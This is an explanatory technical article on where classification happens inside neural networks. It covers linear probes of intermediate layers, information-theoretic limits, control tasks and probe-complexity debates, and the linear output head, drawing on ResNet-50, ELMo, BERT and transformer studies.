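# Where classification is computed in neural networks: linear probes of intermediate layers and the output head

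## How a neural network classifies and what a linear probe measures

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and gives a score to each class in a fixed set. It computes the scores in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer, called the output head, produces the scores. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

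Only the head produces class scores, but a researcher can often predict the class quite well by training a small separate classifier on the numbers from a layer halfway through the network. If this classifier only multiplies the numbers by weights and adds them up, it is a linear probe. What its success implies about where the network classifies depends on how both the network and the probe work.

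### The parts of a network

The numbers a layer produces for one input are called its activations. Together they form a vector, which is the layer's representation of that input. A basic layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

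Without the nonlinear step, adding layers would gain nothing, because two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one. Suppose the input is a single number x, that the inputs −3 and 3 belong to class A, and that 0 belongs to class B. A linear classifier on x can only pick a cut-off and assign everything above it to one class and everything below it to the other, so it can't separate −3 and 3 from 0. Now let a layer compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The inputs −3, 3 and 0 become (0, 3), (3, 0) and (0, 0), and the linear rule "class A if the two numbers add up to more than 1.5" classifies all three correctly. The layer added no information about the class, since x already determined it. It made the class linearly available, meaning that a linear rule can compute it from the layer's output.

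The output head is usually a single linear map from the final representation h to the logits, one score per class. It computes them as z = Wh + b, where W has one row of weights and b has one bias for each class. If h = (2, 1), the biases are zero, and the rows of W are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "car", the logits are 2, 1 and −2. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which here gives about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit, here "cat", is also the most probable.

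During training, the algorithm computes the cross-entropy for each example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Backpropagation then computes how to adjust every weight, in the head and in all the layers before it, to lower the cross-entropy. Training therefore pushes the earlier layers to produce outputs from which the head can get the class with a linear map.

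Many networks also have shortcuts around their layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built image classifiers from blocks that compute y = F(x) + x, where F stands for two or three layers with ReLU between them. Each block adds a correction to its input, so it does not have to build a new representation from scratch. Where no correction would help, training can push F towards zero. Their 50-layer network, ResNet-50, has 16 of these nonlinear blocks in groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3. After the last block, it averages each feature over the image and applies a single linear map, the head, followed by a softmax. The head has 1,000 outputs, one for each class in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation.

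The transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, applies the same additive design to text. The text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each at its own position, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector. From there on, every position carries a running sum, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A layer has two sublayers:

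- Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over the positions it can draw on, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their contents to the stream.
- The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. In the original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), it computes max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2, that is, a linear map, a ReLU and a second linear map. The vectors there had 512 numbers and the MLP widened them to 2,048 in between.

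Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole layer as h_k = h_(k−1) + Attn_k(h_(k−1)) + MLP_k(h′_k), where h′_k is the stream after attention has added its part. The stream at layer k therefore equals the original embedding plus everything that the sublayers up to k have added. At the end, a head computes one logit for each token in the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this head the unembedding. In this sense, a language model is also a classifier, with the possible next tokens as its classes.

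Because the residual stream is a sum, information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Finding a concept at layer 20 therefore doesn't show that it was computed there. It may have been present since layer 5, and attention may have brought it from another position, where an earlier layer computed it.

### Training a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed attaching a linear classifier to every layer of a network and comparing the results. They suggest thinking of the probes as thermometers that measure temperature at many points at once without altering it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea in language research to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical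 and semantic properties. He treats Alain and Bengio's proposal as a concurrent one for computer vision, though later work usually credits their paper with the linear probe.

To probe layer k, the researcher freezes the network's weights, runs labelled inputs through the network, and records the representation h_k of each input. The probe is a new weight matrix W_k and bias vector b_k. The researcher fits them by cross-entropy so that softmax(W_k h_k + b_k) gives high probability to the correct labels, then measures accuracy on held-out inputs. Doing this at every layer and plotting accuracy or error against layer number gives a depth profile.

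Alain and Bengio define the measurement in terms of the best possible linear classifier for a layer, or one very near it. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a careful researcher can come close to that ideal on the training data. Probes with several layers lose this guarantee, which is one reason Alain and Bengio don't use them. It makes sense to run the network once, save the representations and train the probe on those, because training is then much faster. With a pretrained ResNet-50, they could process about 100 training images per second, but about 6,000 per second once they had saved the representations to disk.

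The probe has the same form as the head, with a matrix, a bias vector and a softmax. Backpropagation trains the head together with the layers before it, so those layers adapt to the head. The probe is trained later, on layers whose weights are fixed. In Alain and Bengio's set-up, the training signal stops at the probe, which their diagrams show with a diode, a component that lets current through in only one direction. The network's output does not depend on the probe, so deleting it leaves every logit unchanged.

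A probe can also be trained on different labels from the network's. Alain and Bengio used the same classes for both, but the method does not require this. Belinkov gives the example of a network trained to judge the sentiment of a text and a probe trained to predict parts of speech from its layers. The probe then has its own dataset, labels and score. Belinkov considers this disconnect between two separately trained systems a main limitation of the method, because the probe's score measures performance on a task that the network was not performing.

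Linear probes are still in use a decade later, partly because they take little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which compares classifiers for monitoring Google's Gemini language models, uses a probe with a single weight vector w as a baseline. The probe multiplies the activations at each position by w and averages the scores over the text. A transformer has a separate representation at every position, so a probe must either combine positions or select among them, and a probe on the last token may give a different result from one that averages.

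### What Alain and Bengio found

Their ResNet-50 results are the clearest example of a depth profile. They placed one probe on the raw image and one after each residual block, and trained each to predict which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes an image belongs to. Random guessing would give an error rate of 0.999.

| Where the probe sits | Probe error | Average fall per block since the row above |
|---|---|---|
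| Input image | 0.99 | |
| After block 8 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| After block 13 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| After block 16 (the last) | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A linear classifier on raw pixels is close to useless. A linear classifier on the activations halfway through the network gets about a quarter of the images right, and one three blocks before the end gets about half right. Calculations from the reported errors show that error falls more per block in the later blocks than in the earlier ones, but no single block accounts for most of the fall. He et al. had already found that the corrections F(x) in trained residual networks are generally small, and one would expect blocks that each change their input a little to reduce the error gradually.

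Alain and Bengio saw the same pattern in Inception v3, a Google image classifier with branching paths, which they trained on ImageNet for two weeks. Probe error fell very steadily with depth, but these measurements are rougher. One of the places they wanted to probe had 426,320 activations, so a full probe for 1,000 classes would have needed over 400 million weights. They instead gave every probe a random sample of 1,000 activations. They concede that no simple way of doing this was fair to all layers, since the sample covered a quarter of the representation at some layers and a tiny fraction at others. The errors are therefore poor estimates of what full linear probes would reach. The direction of the trend is more credible, because 13 of the 17 probes were on layers with more than 100,000 activations and so sampled similarly small fractions of them.

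Depth alone does not lower probe error. In a toy experiment, Alain and Bengio fed data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly into a 32-layer network with random, untrained weights. The probe on the input made almost no errors, but the error rose with each layer towards 0.50, the level of a coin flip. Random weights had the opposite effect in a small network for classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which had two convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image) and two ordinary ones. Before any training, probe error fell from 8 percent on the input to 2 percent further in, with the largest gain at the first ReLU. A few random nonlinear features can therefore make an easy problem easier, while a long stack of random layers can make it much harder. For this reason, a drop in probe error across a layer is not by itself evidence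 that the layer learned anything during training.

Alain and Bengio's most instructive case is a deliberately bad network with 128 layers of 128 units each, far more than MNIST needs. Ordinary training failed on it. They then added a skip connection that carried the input directly to layer 64, alongside the output of layer 63, and the network trained and its loss fell. Even after long training, the probes found nothing that a linear classifier could use in layers 1 to 63, though they did in the layers above the skip connection. Alain and Bengio had hoped that the network would first learn to use the upper half and later bring in the lower half. The weights in the lower half were not zero, but according to Alain and Bengio no useful signal passed through them, a problem that the loss alone would not have revealed.

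The diagnosis is very plausible because the input had a direct route around the dead half. But the probes showed only that the digit was not linearly available in those layers. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent, since a layer may hold it in a form that no linear map can extract. Cutting the lower half out of the network and checking whether the output changed would have tested the diagnosis directly.

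Alain and Bengio call the steady rise in linear separability across the layers of trained networks "purely an indirect consequence of enforcing this constraint on the last layer", where the constraint is that the head is linear. On this reading, the final representation has to suit a linear classifier, and the network builds that representation gradually over many layers, so the classes become partly separable in the middle layers as a by-product. ResNet-50 supports this reading because it shows the trend even though its only head is at the end, and its training loss does not directly require the middle layers to separate the classes. Inception v3 is weaker support because it also has an auxiliary head, a second classifier attached partway through the network, whose loss directly trains a middle layer to separate the classes. The reading does not explain why the improvement is so regular,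 which Alain and Bengio say needs a deeper investigation.

If they are right, a probe's success in the middle layers is mainly a sign of how the network prepares its input for the head. Later authors have often drawn a stronger conclusion. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained a linear classifier on preprocessed activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, to predict whether a statement was true. The classifier reached 94 percent accuracy on test statements. The paper takes this to show that the model determines whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers, even where later layers go on to produce a false answer. But the experiment showed only that a classifier outside the model can separate true from false statements at layer 12. It did not establish that the model itself determines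 truth there, or that its later layers rely on the result. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, likewise distinguish the formation of a representation, where a feature becomes linearly decodable, from its use, where later computation depends on it; probes provide evidence only about formation.

The ResNet-50 figures are open to the same doubts. It is unclear how much of the 0.51 error after block 13 reflects the representation at that point and how much reflects the probe. It is also unclear whether the head can be ruled out as the source of the network's decision just because a linear map can already classify about half the images after that block. Nor is it clear which blocks turn the image into a form from which the class can be read, and which only pass along what earlier blocks made available.

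## Information in a layer, and what a linear probe's accuracy shows

The probes on ResNet-50 had an error rate of 51 percent after block 13 and 31 percent after block 16. The last three blocks made more of the information about the class usable by a linear classifier. They could not have added any, because a block computes its output from its input alone, so any information about the class in the output was already in the input. Much of the disagreement about probes comes from confusing the information a layer contains with the part of it that a linear classifier can use.

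### Information cannot increase with depth

Information theory measures the uncertainty about a class label Y by its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. Two equally common classes give 1 bit, and 1,000 equally common classes give about 10. The mutual information between the label and the representation h_k at layer k is the uncertainty that disappears once h_k is known:

I(Y; h_k) = H(Y) − H(Y | h_k)

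The label, the input X and the successive layers form a chain, Y → X → h_1 → h_2 → …, in which each layer depends only on the one before it. For any such chain the data processing inequality holds:

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h_1) ≥ I(Y; h_2) ≥ …

h_1 is at least as informative about the class as h_2, because any rule that predicts the class from h_2 can predict it equally well from h_1 by running layer 2 first.

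The inequality applies to everything the network carries forward at a given depth. In a transformer, a single position can gain information from one layer to the next because attention can bring it in from other positions, but all positions together cannot. Similarly, in Alain and Bengio's 128-layer network, layer 64 may hold more information about the digit than layer 63, because a skip connection feeds the input directly to layer 64.

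Alain and Bengio began from this inequality. Whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it. They print a photograph of a lion next to a hex dump (the file's raw bytes as text) and note that only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape. In their view, networks produce representations that are convenient for computation, and information content is the wrong measure of that convenience.

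In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to produce identical vectors in BERT, a language model from Google, setting aside the limited precision of computer numbers. If no two sentences do, one can in principle recover the sentence from BERT's output, so the output contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. By the same argument, mutual information would stay constant with depth in such a network, even though probe accuracy can rise steeply.

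### The XOR network, step by step

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the difference. The exclusive or (XOR) of two binary inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

No linear classifier gets all four inputs right. One that did would need weights w_1 and w_2 and a bias b such that the two inputs in class 1 give w_1 + b > 0 and w_2 + b > 0, and the two in class 0 give b ≤ 0 and w_1 + w_2 + b ≤ 0. Adding the first two inequalities gives w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0, but adding the last two gives w_1 + w_2 + 2b ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. A linear classifier can get three of the four right with the rule "class 1 if x_1 + x_2 > 0.5", which fails only on (1,1).

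Now add a layer with h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1).

| Input | Class | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | h_1 − 2h_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

Before the ReLU, the layer has only multiplied and added. The inputs land on three points along a straight line, with class 1 in the middle. Since (1, 0) is the midpoint of (0, −1) and (2, 1), any linear score there is the average of the scores at the two ends and can't exceed both, so a linear probe still gets at most three of the four inputs right. The ReLU changes only the −1 in the table's first row, to 0. The three points are then no longer on a straight line, and the score h_1 − 2h_2 with a cut-off of 0.5 classifies every input correctly.

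The layer also loses information. It maps (0,1) and (1,0) to the same vector, so nothing after it can determine which of the two inputs was 1. If the four inputs are equally common, the layer keeps 1.5 of the input's 2 bits. It still keeps the full bit of information about the class, and a linear classifier can now use it.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that a linear step leaves linear separability unchanged if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. The XOR layer does merge two inputs, but merging them in a linear step cannot help either, because a linear probe applied after that step is equivalent to a linear probe on the step's input. Any gain in the best possible linear accuracy must therefore come from a nonlinear step.

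Nonlinear steps can also make classes harder to separate. Wei and colleagues measure separability by drawing a boundary that keeps every example of class A on one side and counting the examples of other classes that unavoidably fall on that side too. They show that ReLU and the smoother activation functions GELU and SiLU can move some of these other examples out, but can also let others back in. They derive conditions on the activation's inputs that guarantee better separability. In 18,360 controlled evaluations, all starting from partly separable data, these conditions guaranteed an improvement in 5,841 cases where the classes still overlapped afterwards.

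A probe on "layer 5" may be attached before or after the activation function, and the best possible linear accuracy can differ between the two. A linear map alone cannot raise the best possible accuracy. If measured accuracy rises across a linear map, the cause is probably how the probe was fitted. For instance, a penalty on large weights acts differently once the map has rescaled the features.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

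Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that takes account of what a predictor can compute. They fix a predictive family V, which is a set of models that each turn an input into a probability distribution over labels. The only condition on V is that its models can always ignore the input. V-entropy and V-information are then:

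H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that model f assigns to label y given input x, and ∅ means no input. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any model in the family can approach. V-information is how much the input lowers that cross-entropy.

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear maps followed by a softmax, V-information is the most information a linear probe can extract. Each trained probe is one member of V, so its expected cross-entropy on new data can't be lower than H_V(Y | h_k), and the V-information calculated from that cross-entropy is a lower bound on the true value.

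In the XOR example, the mutual information between the input and the class is 1 bit, but the linear V-information is 0 for the raw inputs and 1 bit after the ReLU. On the raw inputs, the linear model with the lowest cross-entropy gives both classes a probability of one half every time, because any change that lowers the loss on one input raises it at least as much on the others. A probe trained by cross-entropy on these inputs would therefore do no better than chance, even though a linear rule with 75 percent accuracy exists. Accuracy and V-information are different quantities, though they usually rise and fall together.

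Xu and colleagues illustrate the definition with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with an opponent's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For a family V of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted text has close to zero V-information, while the decrypted text has a lot. Decryption creates usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for V-information. A network that turns pixels into linearly separable features also creates usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may encode a label in a highly nonlinear form, with high mutual information but low usable information.

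A rising depth profile is therefore a rise in estimated linear V-information. The estimate comes from a finite number of examples and can be too high or too low.

### What inflates a probe's accuracy

A linear probe on a large representation has many weights, and with enough weights it can fit labels that have nothing to do with the representation. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact limits. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which means no three on a line in the plane, no four on a plane in three-dimensional space, and so on. There are 2^N ways to divide the points into two classes. A linear classifier with a bias can produce this many of them:

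C(N, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d} (N−1 choose k)

For the four corners of a square, N = 4 and d = 2, so C = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A line cannot produce the other two of the 16 divisions, XOR and its opposite. When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes all the binomial coefficients and equals 2^(N−1), so C = 2^N and every division is possible. With 4,096 features, a common size for a language model's representation, and 2,000 training examples, a linear probe can reach 100 percent training accuracy on any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips. With 8,194 examples, it could still fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

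Training accuracy is not useful evidence in this setting, and Alain and Bengio warned that probes with too many features would give meaningless measurements. Xu and colleagues prove that if the log probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the V-information measured on N examples differs from the true value by at most 4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N). R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can match random noise on N examples. A family that can fit any labels has a large R, so the bound guarantees very little.

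Researchers deal with this by scoring the probe on examples it was not trained on. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, had only 100 examples for probes with 8,192 inputs. He scored each probe by cross-validation, penalised large weights, and chose the penalty's strength by a second cross-validation nested inside the first. To measure how accurate a probe would appear with meaningless labels, he also shuffled the labels 200 times per layer and reran the whole procedure each time. From layer 16 onward, accuracy was higher with the real labels than in any of the 200 shuffled runs.

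Overfitting is a minor concern for the ResNet-50 profile, because Alain and Bengio report errors on validation images. They also averaged each feature over the image, which left at most 2,048 features for a probe, far fewer than the number of training images in ImageNet. But the averaging complicates comparisons between layers, because it left the probes with 256 features in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. The largest single fall in error, from 0.51 to 0.41, came at block 14, where the number of features doubled. Some of that fall may come from the larger probe, although doubling the features is not enough by itself, since the error hardly changed at the two earlier doublings (0.88 to 0.87 and 0.76 to 0.77). If Alain and Bengio averaged the input image in the same way, the probe there had only three features, the mean red, green and blue, and its error of 0.99 doesn't show how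 well a linear classifier could do with all the pixels.

#### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well even on held-out data by memorising a feature that the training and test examples share. The standard example is a part-of-speech probe, which could learn to recognise individual words and store a tag for each, then score well on new sentences made of the same words.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a measure called selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags in use at random, and the word keeps that tag in every context. They train the same kind of probe on these tags. Since the tags are random, the representation can't encode them as a linguistic property, and the probe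 can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers. On the first layer, a linear probe got 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 percent on the real tags but 92.8 percent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit probes' complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity. Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on the property or on something else, as Barez and colleagues explain. It doesn't prove that the representation lacks the property.

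Selectivity can also change which layer ranks highest. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for the linear probe, with the control accuracies in the first and last rows obtained by subtraction.

| Representation | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

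Part-of-speech probes are most accurate on layer 1, and on layer 2 they are hardly more accurate than on a layer with random weights. Layer 2 is clearly ahead in selectivity, however. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes there use it as a shortcut. This is plausible, but layer 2's higher selectivity comes entirely from lower control accuracy, which shows that probes there have less access to word identity, not that part of speech is more available.

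The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies hidden states from a model's written reasoning into other runs, which is called patching, and uses probes to predict whether each patch will succeed. Patches with states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so chance is 0.5.

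#### Baselines without the network's training

Other baselines keep the labels and replace the representation, for example with one from an untrained network of the same architecture. With random weights, the recurrent layer in the table above came within a percentage point of ELMo's best accuracy, and untrained layers also helped Alain and Bengio's MNIST probes. Only the margin over such a baseline can be attributed to training.

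A probe on a hidden layer can also be compared with a probe on the raw input or something close to it. On MNIST, a linear probe on the pixels is already 92 percent accurate, so an accuracy of 95 percent in some hidden layer would mean little. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of its context. In English, the parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, and the best probe on BERT left 0.23. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues take this to mean that most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes part of speech a poor test of what a contextual model adds.

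When the label is the model's own behaviour, a good baseline is to probe a different model. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama 3.3 70B 100 requests for text with a mildly inappropriate tone or emphasis, and the model replied to 42 of them with clarifying questions. He trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model replied, to predict which requests would get clarifying questions. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 0.5) peaked at 0.866.

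He then trained an identical probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of these responses, and it reached an accuracy of 0.72. The small model could not have been representing a decision that the large model was about to make, so the probe must have relied on properties of the prompts. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that the requests that drew questions were more ambiguous. The small model's probe achieved about 60 percent of the margin over chance that the large model's probe did. He adds that some of the remaining 14 points may reflect only that the larger model represents the same prompts in more detail. With 100 examples, each of these accuracies is also uncertain by several points. The control is easy to run, and a probe said to detect a model's "decision" is hard to interpret without it.

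### What lowers a probe's accuracy

A linear probe can also miss a concept that the layer holds, most obviously when the layer encodes it nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues list several such cases. Csordás and colleagues found that a type of recurrent network encodes the position of a token in concentric shells, and Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No linear rule can separate an inner shell from the shell around it. But whether a linear probe can read a nonlinear code also depends on the label. In the circle, a straight line can separate any single day from the other six, so a probe with one score per day could work, but a linear probe would fail on a label that alternates around the circle.

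The Othello experiments that Lee and colleagues describe show how much the choice of label matters. Nanda and colleagues probed a transformer trained on the moves of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Probes for whether the piece was "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent's) reached 99 percent at the fourth layer. Colour is the XOR of ownership and the player to move, since a piece is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even when ownership and the player to move are both linearly available in a layer, just as it fails on the raw XOR inputs. Someone who tried only the colour labels might have concluded that the network did not represent the board, or did so nonlinearly.

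Information can also be spread over token positions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to multiple-choice questions with four options. They applied the probes throughout the model's written reasoning. A linear probe, which takes one token's activation at a time, reached 31.85 percent accuracy at its best layer, compared with about 28 percent for chance. An attention probe, which combines activations across positions using learned weights, reached 87.98 percent at the same layer. They conclude that the model does not maintain its answer at every token, so a probe on an arbitrary token usually fails to find it.

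The size of the gap calls for some caution because the linear probe used the training settings that had worked best for the attention probe. These settings can matter a great deal. At a learning rate 100 times lower, the attention probe fell to 25.5 percent. A poorly trained probe can give a false negative even when the information is easy to access.

The attention probe may also work out part of the answer itself, since it has access to the whole text so far. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained the same probe on random labels, and it reached only 28.24 percent. But this control is much weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, where words recur between training and test sentences, so a probe can score well by memorising their random tags. On new questions, no probe trained on random labels can beat chance, however powerful it is. Better evidence is that the same kind of probe did much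 worse on the layers before layer 20. Those layers also hold the text, so a probe that solved the questions by itself should have had more success there.

### The dispute over probe complexity

If linear probes miss so much, a researcher might simply use a stronger probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue for exactly this. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. Any probe q gives a lower bound:

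I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy. The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the probe's predictions and the true probabilities, so a better probe always gives a tighter bound. On this view, the best choice is the most accurate probe available, whatever its size. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes the structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task from a representation only if the information is in it.

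Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising words, since it is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their larger probe tended to mislabel singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural, and suggested that the probe was combining features in a way that misrepresents the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that mistakes are a reason to use a better probe, and that the larger probe was more accurate overall.

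*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection, that success on random tags may not come from the probe alone. Its method has a language model output the tag in response to a learned prompt. This scored 74.48 percent on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method itself learns little. Hewitt and Liang's own results support the objection, because the same linear probe scored between 65 and 76 percent on random tags depending on the representation. Control accuracy therefore partly measures how easily a probe can recover word identity from the representation.

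Pimentel and colleagues accept that if BERT's output contains exactly the information in the sentence, a perfect probe measures only how well sentences determine grammar, not anything about BERT. It would give the same result for every layer and for the raw text. They concede that researchers who prefer simple probes may care about how easily the information can be extracted, and they recommend that future work define this properly. Their experiments also suggest that ease of extraction matters. In several languages BERT appeared to have less information than fastText, by 0.13 bits in Turkish for instance, which should be impossible if BERT's output determines the word. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from limited data.

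Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one such measure. They imagine that Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the online version of their method, Alice sends the first small block of labels without a model. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next, larger block. With n examples, K classes and blocks ending at t_1 < t_2 < … < t_S = n, the total cost is:

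L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θ_i}(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1}, …, x_{t_{i+1}})

The parameters θ_i come from training on the first t_i examples. A label that a probe can learn from a few examples takes few bits to send, while one that requires a lot of memorising takes many, even if the probe ends up equally accurate on both. The method therefore doesn't need a limit on the size of the probe.

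Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a large probe that has two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode, and at layer 1 they took more than five times as many. Voita and Titov also found code length more stable than accuracy across ten probe settings. Code length does not settle the dispute over ELMo's layers, because the real tags take the fewest bits to encode from layer 1, while selectivity was higher at layer 2.

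Pimentel and colleagues are right that a restricted probe underestimates mutual information. But mutual information never rises with depth, so it cannot locate a step in a network that makes the class easier to extract. To find such a step, a researcher has to choose a predictive family that suits whatever is supposed to use the representation. The output head is linear, so a linear probe is the right test of whether a linear head could already get the class from layer k. The layers after k are nonlinear, and a linear probe can easily miss what they could extract. A small nonlinear probe, similar in size to the next layer, is a closer match for them, provided the experiment controls for memorisation.

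## What the output head does and what it cannot do

An output head has the same form as a linear probe, so it has the same limits. If the classes aren't linearly separable in the last representation, no choice of weights in the head can separate them. The head's weights determine which linear function of that representation becomes the network's output.

### How a linear head divides up the representations

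For a single class c, the head's formula z = Wh + b becomes z_c = w_c·h + b_c, where w_c is that class's row of W and w_c·h is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors. Since the largest logit wins, the boundary between classes c and d lies where

(w_c − w_d)·h + (b_c − b_d) = 0

This is the equation of a hyperplane, which is a line if h has two numbers, a plane if it has three, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. In the earlier example, "cat" had the weights (1, 0), "dog" had (0, 1), and the biases were zero. The two classes therefore tie on the line h_1 = h_2, and the image at (2, 1) is on the cat side. Raising the bias for "dog" to 2 shifts the line to h_1 = h_2 + 2, so the image is classified as a dog. Doubling the weights for "dog" instead tilts the line to h_1 = 2h_2, which puts the image exactly on the boundary. Lengthening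 a class's weight vector tends to enlarge the region assigned to that class.

If a linear head assigns two representations to the same class, it also assigns every point on the straight line between them to that class. It therefore can't compute XOR from the raw inputs, because the point (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the two inputs of each class and would have to belong to both classes.

The head also discards much of what the last layer contains. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in that layer and 1,000 classes. The differences between the classes' weight vectors span at most 999 dimensions, so h can change along at least 1,049 dimensions without affecting any class probability. A linear probe for some other label could succeed using only those dimensions.

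### Why the last layer must make the classes linearly available

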